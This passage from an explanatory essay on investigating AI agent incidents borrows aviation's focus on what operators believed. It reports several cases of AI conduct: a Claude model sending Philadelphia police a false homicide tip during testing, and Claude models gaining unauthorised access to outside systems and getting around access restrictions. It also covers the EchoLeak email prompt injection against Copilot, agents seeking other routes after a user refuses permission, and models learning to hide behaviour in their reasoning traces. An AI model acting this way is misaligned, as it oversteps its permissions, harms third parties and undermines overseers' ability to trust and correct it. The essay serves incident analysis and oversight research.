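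Ezell and colleagues also borrowed from aviation, where investigators classify the causes of human error, but they applied this approach to the agent. Their "cognitive errors" are failures by the agent to observe, understand, decide or act correctly, and they stressed that the term does not imply a human-like mind. They asked developers to keep a description of what the agent was probably trying to achieve each time it used a tool, but their list of information to retain has no equivalent entry for what the user expected.

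Ezell and colleagues used their framework to examine EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. A malicious email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without any action by the user. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or had identified them and complied anyway. A full log might help settle this, but it would contain little about the user, who had no decision to make.

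*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as at an early stage and notes that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. One method it discusses uses language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. This could help investigators sort a large collection, but if a report does not record what the user believed, the model could easily supply a plausible belief without evidence.

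| Record | What the system did | What it displayed | What the operator noticed | What the operator believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Not specified | Not specified, except who verified a biometric match | Not required |
| UN Regulation 157 | Changes of control, emergency manoeuvres, failures | Demands to take over | The car's estimate of whether the driver was available | Not required |
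| Agent's activity log | Nearly all inputs, outputs and uses of tools | The text returned, but not always the screen | Partly, from replies and approvals | Fragments, mostly in prompts |

### A driver who expected the car to stop

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had been standing with her beside the Tahoe.

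The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) includes data from the car and the account of its driver, McGee, of what he had expected it to do. Autopilot limited its own speed to 45 miles per hour on the kind of road he was driving on, but McGee was pressing the accelerator. Sixty-six seconds before the collision, the car displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake. It then detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe it hit, but it did not warn McGee about them or apply its emergency brakes.

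The accounts conflict over what alert McGee received in the last two seconds before impact. The court treated it as undisputed that Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert, but also wrote that McGee had received no alerts after the one about braking. The Star's *Tesla spars in court over Autopilot alert two seconds before crash* (2025) reports that Tesla's lawyer described the final alert as audible at the trial and played the sound to the jury. McGee was looking for his phone on the floor, so he could have heard a chime but would probably have missed a message on the dashboard. Even if he had reacted immediately, he would have had only about 150 feet to stop.

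#### What McGee said he believed

McGee testified that he knew he was responsible for driving safely and that Autopilot would not stop for signs or traffic lights, but that he thought it would stop for a parked car. These statements are compatible, and they describe his understanding of Autopilot more precisely than the vehicle data could. Someone with that understanding would have had a reason to look up for a junction but less reason to worry about an obstacle.

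The braking alert should have corrected his belief, at least while his foot was on the accelerator. He may not have seen it, or he may have thought it applied to cruise control but not to emergency braking. The data on the alert would be the same in either case.

McGee gave this account after the crash, and it reduced his share of the blame. The court quoted him telling the emergency operator and the police that he had been using cruise control and looked down. In those quotes, he did not say he had expected the car to stop. This omission is weak evidence against his later account, because a driver in shock is unlikely to volunteer what he believed about the braking system.

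Other data can support opposite conclusions. McGee had received 23 Autopilot "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and carry on with Autopilot. He had ample notice that it required his attention, but he may also have concluded from so many uneventful lapses that it could manage without him. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, inferred that he thought the car would "pick up his slack", although he had not said so.

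In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 people (about 7%) thought the car could drive itself. McGee did not believe that, so the survey shows that misunderstanding was fairly common but not how many drivers made his particular mistake.

#### How the case ended

In August 2025 the jury found McGee two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible. Tesla's share, including punitive damages, was $243 million. Claims Journal reported that in an earlier ruling the judge had cited McGee's expectation that Autopilot would avoid the collision as a reason not to treat him as solely responsible. In February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict, according to Carrier Management (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief asking the appeal court to set the verdict aside.

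The police investigator in the case tried to get the Autopilot data from Tesla but never received it, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial*. In an air accident, an independent authority takes charge of the recorders. Without a similar arrangement for AI systems, the company whose design is in question may decide who can read the log.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

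On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip mentioned "seeing someone matching the description", although the page did not describe a suspect, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported.

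The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several kinds of unintended action. In other cases, models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

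The operators here were the staff who had set up an automated test, and their instructions are the best evidence of what they expected. Those instructions barred the model from buying things, logging in or opening accounts, and from entering personal data or sending anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. They may have overlooked forms or allowed them deliberately, since many harmless tasks, such as searching a web page, involve one. The model's log would be the same in both cases, so an investigator would need earlier drafts of the instructions or an interview with whoever wrote them to tell which was true.

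#### Recorded, but not read

Anthropic could quote the tip word for word, so a missing record did not cause the delay. The company has far more logs than people can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published a month earlier, covers four more serious cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of relevant transcripts. In August the company found the fourth, which dated from January.

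Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript, working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 77 years. Anthropic therefore had little choice but to use a model for the review, so its knowledge of what its models did depends partly on how accurate Claude's review was.

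With delays like these, logs can be deleted before anyone discovers the incident. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. That default did not apply to the company's own tests. But if a customer's agent had sent a similar tip and nobody had noticed for 81 days, the log could have been deleted seven weeks before the discovery. The January case took more than six months to find, so even the AI Act's minimum retention period might have been too short.

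#### When the operators misread the mode

The four cybersecurity cases involved something very close to mode confusion. The tests were supposed to run in a simulation without internet access, and Claude's prompts included that description. A misconfiguration connected the models to the real internet, but Anthropic's staff and the outside partner that built the tests apparently believed the models were offline.

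Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. The transcripts contained the same evidence, so people could have seen it too. The prompt only partly shows what those people believed, because test designers often describe a fictional situation on purpose. Investigators would also need to see the network settings and ask the staff who had checked them.

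METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is investigating these cases under an agreement with Anthropic. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The employees can give METR information that no agent log contains, much as the surviving pilots of Asiana 214 gave the NTSB information that was not in the flight recorders.

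### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

Engineers had written down the conditions for the autothrottle's retard flare mode, and those conditions were the same on every flight. Investigators could therefore check the Turkish Airlines crew's beliefs against them and say that the crew had misunderstood the autothrottle. Nobody can write a similar list of the conditions under which Claude Haiku 4.5 will submit a form, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and the same prompt can produce different actions on different runs.

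A belief about such a system may therefore be right most of the time. Suppose an agent asks before sending an email in 98% of runs. A user who watches 50 runs has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing it ask every time, and could then reasonably conclude that it always asks. Over 500 runs, it would send about ten emails without asking. Calling the user's belief a misunderstanding seems harsh, since it matched everything the user had seen.

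Investigators of AI systems can run the model again many times from the same inputs, whereas accident investigators rarely get more than a dozen crews. If a model misbehaves in about 2% of 1,000 reruns, investigators know its true rate to within about one percentage point. To rerun the model, they need the exact model and settings, which Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping, and stored copies of the web pages it retrieved. Reruns show how often the model acts in a certain way, but not whether its operator had any reason to expect it.

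Reasoning traces are also less like cockpit speech than they appear. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) even when it was wrong, but their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Ezell and colleagues cited research in which models penalised for what appeared in their traces learned to hide undesirable behaviour. A trace that contains an explicit plan to break a rule can still be useful, but a harmless trace is weak evidence that the model's behaviour had a harmless cause.

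Even a perfectly faithful trace of a model's reasoning would describe the system and not its operator. The cockpit voice recorder is useful because it records the crew, who had to understand the automation. An AI agent's log may contain thousands of words of the model's reasoning and only one sentence from the user.

### Displays and expectations

The comparison with aircraft still holds for the parts of an AI product that are ordinary software. Many agents have settings that determine whether they ask before acting, which files they can change and whether they can reach the internet. These settings are modes with fixed, documented logic, regardless of what the model does. A user who thinks an agent is only drafting a change when it is applying it has mode confusion in the original sense. Investigators can compare the user's belief with the setting and the label on the screen.

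Whether a system's logic is documented also matters less to the operator than to the investigator. Boeing's engineers knew the logic of MCAS and retard flare, but the Lion Air and Turkish Airlines manuals left out information the crews needed. McGee formed his beliefs partly from information on the vehicle and probably from online videos. Like the user of a language model, these operators all had to rely on what they had been told and on how the system had behaved before.

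A wrong expectation can help explain an incident even if nobody could have had a reliable one, because it affects what people check, as it did with the autothrottle on Asiana 214. Staff who believe that a test has no internet access have no reason to watch for messages to real websites. Investigators can also study an automation surprise without knowing why the model acted as it did.

The remedies may differ, however. Boeing could describe HOLD mode more clearly in its manuals, so that pilots who read them would know what the autothrottle would do. A developer can tell users that an agent usually asks before sending an email, but cannot give them a rule for the exceptions. The developer can still limit what the agent is able to do when it does not ask. For example, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably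 catch such behaviour.

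## Ways to record what operators understand

Developers can find out what operators expect an agent to do, even if they cannot give a firm rule for what it will do. Methods range from recording an operator's screen in the background to interviewing the operator about a mistake. Researchers have tried most of these methods in laboratories or simulators, but seldom on people who supervise AI agents at work.

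| Method | What it could add to a log | Use with AI agents so far |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the screen | What the system displayed | Laboratory studies |
| Storing questions, overrides and reversals | Signs of what the operator noticed | Common in coding agents |
| Required statements of intent | A belief stated before the outcome | Tried with programming students |
| Prediction questions | What the operator expects next | Experiments, mostly on games and simpler algorithms |
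| Pausing work to ask questions | What the operator knows at one moment | Apparently only an idea, though common in simulators |
| Eye tracking | Where the operator looked | Laboratory studies |
| Interviews soon after an event | The operator's own account | Research and some incident investigations |

### Recording the screen

An application can save a video of the screen, or it can save the text and layout it displayed, along with the version of the interface. Saving the text and layout needs less storage and leaves out whatever else was on the monitor, but it would not show that another window was covering an important message.

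A saved copy of the screen can show that an operator had little chance of understanding a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving AI agents and users' files, and found uninformative approval requests in 31 of them. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

A recording can also show that the correct information was on the screen. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), an agent operating a web browser reported that it had added three items to a food order. The cart contained only two, but the participant read the report and believed it. An investigator with only the agent's text would not have known about the conflict. The recording could not show whether the participant had looked at both the report and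 the cart.

### Questions, overrides and reversals

Coding agents already store many of their users' prompts, approvals and interruptions, and *SWE-chat* (2026) used recordings of real sessions to study how people correct agents. Questions are particularly informative because a user who asks why the agent deleted a file has noticed the deletion. But users may ask few questions about the agent's work. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), participants asked about the existing code in 27% of their prompts and about the agent's changes in only 11%.

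Approvals are much weaker evidence of what operators understand. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. To test attention, a research company hired by Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

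These testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing manual approval. However, a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), *From Delegation to Action Approval*, also suggests that people approve actions without much thought. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

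Experienced users also leave fewer manual approvals to study. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience.

A fuller record of what users do can show where their checking fails. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short programming tasks and an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some of the faults passed the supplied checks, and participants fixed only 28 of these 71 "silent" defects. The researchers recorded everything the participants typed or ran, then worked out by hand what each check could have revealed:

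- In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant did something beyond the required check.
- In 40, the participant examined a risk connected with the task's requirements.
- In 35, this produced evidence that could reveal the defect.
- In 30, the participant recognised the defect.
- In 26, the participant then fixed it. Participants fixed two more defects in other ways.

In five tasks, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not understand what it meant. Counting only the tests would have made these participants look careful. The more detailed analysis depends on judgment, and two researchers who independently classified a sample of the material agreed on 75% of it.

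A lack of activity is also a poor sign of inattention. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time they spent on defects they fixed, compared with 43% for defects they missed. Some of the best checking may have been silent reading, which a log barely records.

### Statements of intent

Pilots read back a controller's instructions so that the controller can catch a misunderstanding, and call-outs help crew members catch each other's misunderstandings in the cockpit. An agent could similarly ask its operator to write what an action should achieve before the operator approves it. If the operator wrote "keep one copy of each photo", for example, the software could check the planned deletions against that statement.

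The closest tested example comes from education. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes a tool that stopped students from applying AI-written code until they had explained it. The tool treated any insertion of at least two lines or 50 characters as probably AI-written. A second language model scored each explanation, and students with low scores received guiding questions. The tool was meant to make students think, so its scores may not accurately measure what they understood.

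The main weakness of required statements is that people can copy them. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a small web game. Half used a coding agent, and about 79% of the prompts they gave it copied the requirements from the task. Such a prompt would show an investigator what the task was, but not how the student understood it. Operators could also ask another AI system to write the statement for them.

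### Asking what the agent will do next

A prediction question tests an operator's belief before the outcome can influence it. The software delays the agent's next action, hides any text that would reveal it and shows the operator several possible actions to choose from. It then compares the answer with the log. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024), people watched agents play a board game, then predicted which square one of them would take next and explained why.

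Some wrong predictions matter more than others. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) scored predictions by their effect on the game, using the agent's own estimates of winning and losing. At work, an operator who wrongly expects an agent to ask before deleting a file has made a worse mistake than one who wrongly predicts where it will save a new file.

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of whether predictions reflect understanding, with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each person saw a ranked feed, practiced with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People who had correctly described the whole ranking rule were right 97.5% of the time.

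Accurate predictions don't show that people understand a system, because people can predict well from a wrong belief. For every algorithm except the one that ranked posts by likes, most participants had the wrong rule in mind. Yet average accuracy was about 80% or higher for all five algorithms that the researchers had expected to be predictable. It therefore helps to ask people for their reasons too, as *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) did, and for a confidence rating.

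There is less evidence on how well users predict what AI agents will do, but it suggests that many do it badly. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), users generally did not know what to expect when they sent a prompt. Some gave an agent only the first step of a task, planning to continue from there, and the agent treated that step as the whole task.

Researchers can also use old sessions to test users' expectations without interrupting anyone's work. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) had 16 users rank several coding agents, then showed them simulated replays of their own sessions with those agents. The rankings changed, and 15 users agreed they had learned something new about the agents.

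Questions can also cover what an agent has already done. Balepur and colleagues used a language model to write 12 questions about each student's own code. Students who had used the agent scored much lower than those who had written code with help from a limited chatbot. Two people who had not seen the code did no better than chance on a sample of the questions, so the wording did not give away the answers. Students with higher scores also tended to do better when they later had to extend their code without the agent, even after controlling for the code's initial quality, which suggests that the scores measured something practical.

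#### An invented example

Suppose an operator supervises an agent that maintains a company's files. Over four weeks, the software shows her 200 prediction questions, each with four possible answers, at random times. Thirty of her answers don't match the log, so the mismatch rate is 30 ÷ 200 = 15%.

The Wilson method, which works well for small proportions, calculates a 95% confidence interval from the observed rate *p* = 0.15, the number of questions *n* = 200 and *z* = 1.96:

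(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

= (0.1596 ± 0.0504) ÷ 1.0192

The interval runs from about 11% to 21%. It would be wider if the questions came in clusters, because the company learns less from ten questions about one confusing afternoon than from ten questions from different days.

The overall rate suggests that the operator understands the agent fairly well. Grouping the questions by situation gives a different picture:

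| Situation | Questions | Mismatches | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | 80 | 3 | 4% | 1% to 10% |
| Editing files | 60 | 5 | 8% | 4% to 18% |
| Sending data to another service | 35 | 4 | 11% | 5% to 26% |
| After the operator refuses permission | 25 | 18 | 72% | 52% to 86% |

More than half the mismatches come from an eighth of the questions. Someone guessing among four answers would be wrong 75% of the time, so the operator might have no idea what happens after a refusal. But suppose that in 16 of the 18 mismatches she answered "it will stop and ask me", but the agent instead looked for another way to do the same thing. Then she has a specific false belief, and the company knows what to correct. It could change the display to read "Permission refused: trying another method", or make the agent stop.

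The invented belief is plausible. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for alternative paths when a user refuses permission, which can feel like overreach.

Some mismatches would remain even if the operator knew the agent perfectly. If reruns showed that the agent tries another method after 80% of refusals, her best strategy would be to predict that every time, and she would still be wrong in about five of the 25 cases. The company should compare her 18 mismatches with those five, not with zero. It should also choose the groups before seeing the answers, since anyone who tries enough groupings will find one that looks bad by chance.

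### Pausing the work to ask

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulator and question the pilots. She divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Questions for an AI agent's operator might be which file the agent is editing, why it has stopped a test, and what it will do if an upload fails. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, researchers froze a flight simulator six times and asked 38 questions in all. Participants had to turn away from the displays to answer.

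In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) examined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies and suggested the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) as the current best practice. SAGAT detected the difference in awareness that researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. A rival method, which asks questions while the displays stay visible, detected the expected difference 64% of the time.

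Endsley appears to have calculated these rates herself in a 2021 comparison of the two methods. Her company, SA Technologies, lists the comparison among her publications. The rates also depend on whether the original researchers were right to expect a difference. If a new display did not improve awareness, a test that correctly found no change would count as a failure.

Operators' ratings of their own understanding are a poor substitute for test results, though they are easier to collect. Moens and colleagues found that most studies of the most common self-rating scale reported no significant correlation with tests such as SAGAT. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants failed to fix a silent defect in 43 tasks and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of them. In the last of three small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a redesigned display helped 12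 people find an agent's errors faster. Their accuracy hardly changed, but they were more confident when they missed an error.

Good performance does not prove that operators understood the situation either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found only a moderate association between situation awareness and performance.

SAGAT's main weakness is that it requires work to stop, which is hardly possible in real traffic. Many AI agents, by contrast, can pause for a minute without harm. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes some precedent outside simulators, a military exercise in which questions appeared on staff members' screens twice a day. But the times were fixed in advance, so the staff could have prepared.

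### Eye tracking

An eye tracker records continuously and doesn't require the operator to answer questions, but it collects intimate data and can be uncomfortable for people who wear glasses. Gaze is also an uncertain indicator of awareness. Moens and colleagues reported that four of ten studies comparing gaze with SAGAT or a variant of it found a significant correlation.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that gaze did not reliably predict whether someone would fix a silent defect. On average, participants' eyes settled on fewer points per minute in tasks where they succeeded, but the pattern was reversed among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed another. An employer who used the group average to identify inattentive operators might pick out the wrong sessions. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish success from failure.

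Eye tracking could still help reveal when an operator's focus is narrow. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent on websites concentrated on the path it chose and were less aware of the rest of the page. Thirteen of them also said they had to infer why the agent made its choices, and an eye tracker cannot record those inferences.

### Interviews soon after an event

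Interviews are the most direct method but, as with surviving pilots, also the most dependent on memory. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues about the supplied check and some further tests: "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The activity log listed the tests but not this assumption. The assumption seems to be common, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) also found developers treating test results as guarantees that an agent's code was correct.

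A company could begin with a short form like the questionnaire in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which asks what the user was trying to do, what the agent did, what went wrong and how easy it was to notice. The operator should answer before seeing the log, for the same reason that investigators should hear a surviving pilot's account before showing the pilot any flight data.

An error has to be found before anyone can interview the operator about it, and even then the operator may have little to report. In interviews before their experiment, several people told Dissanayake and colleagues that they did not realise they weren't checking an AI system's work until its output went wrong.

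### How questions affect the work

As in a simulator, questions can change what people watch. Moens and colleagues cite a review in which none of 11 studies found that SAGAT harmed performance or increased workload, while six of 15 found such harm from questions asked during the task. Questions could also make operators better at their jobs, which would be good for safety but bad for measurement. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before they saw their first results and 18 of 35 afterwards, though practice may explain part of the improvement. To measure the effect, a company could ask questions in a random half of sessions and compare how many harmless planted errors operators catch with and without them.

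Operators may also start answering as automatically as they approve. The best way to prevent this is to ask rarely. Ten questions a day at ten seconds each would take less than two minutes, and would produce the 200 answers in the example after 20 working days. The software could also shuffle the answer choices and occasionally ask very easy questions, since an operator who gets these wrong is probably clicking without reading.

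Operators may already find supervision mentally demanding, as many developers told Wu and colleagues, and even rare questions add to their workload. Letting operators postpone a question makes it less disruptive. However, they will tend to answer when they are less busy, so the record will omit the moments when they are most likely to misunderstand the agent. The software should at least record each postponement so that investigators know which moments are missing.

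One person may supervise too many agents to answer questions about every action. Fifty agents taking 100 actions a day would produce 100,000 actions in 20 working days, and 200 questions would cover 0.2% of them. This small share has little effect on the precision of the overall rate, which depends almost entirely on the number of questions. Rare situations are harder to measure. One that accounts for 1% of actions would receive about two questions, so the software would have to sample it more heavily and correct for this when calculating the overall rate.

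Questions for someone supervising many agents could also be simpler. *ParallelPilot* (2026) asked users to rate the statement "At any moment, I knew what each agent was working on". A test could name one agent and ask the operator what it is doing. If the operator cannot answer for most of the agents, nobody is really supervising them, and the company needs more operators or fewer agents.

When nobody asked an operator what they believed at a given moment, a language model can guess, but a plausible guess is not evidence of what the operator believed. The same is true of beliefs inferred from incident reports. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026) provides notes on what collaborators were thinking at each step, which researchers can use to test a model's guesses.

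### Who could see the answers

A manager or lawyer could see the 30 mismatches in the example as a list of the operator's failings. An operator who expects this may refuse to take part or give whatever answer seems safest. One protection is to store less. The explanation tool for students recorded the length and score of each explanation but not its content. This protected the students' privacy, but nobody could later find out what a student had misunderstood. For investigating incidents, it would be better to keep the content and restrict access to it.

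Access rules would have to settle at least the following:

- who can connect an answer with a named operator, and whether an independent gatekeeper should do it, as in flight data monitoring
- whether an employer may use the answers for discipline, pay or promotion, and what exception to make for deliberate misconduct
- how long to keep the material, given that companies can take months to discover an incident
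- how to remove passwords, private messages and customers' data from screen recordings
- what the AI developer may see if the operator works for another company
- whether operators can read their own records and add comments
- when a court or regulator can obtain the material

An employer cannot settle the last point alone, because its promises do not bind a court. Aviation has laws that give cockpit recordings and witness statements special protection, and operators of AI systems would need similar laws.

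If a company learns that its operators misread an agent after most refusals and changes nothing, keeping the results secret would also protect the company while leaving the operators open to blame. The rules could keep individual answers confidential but still require the company to give investigators the mismatch rates for each situation.
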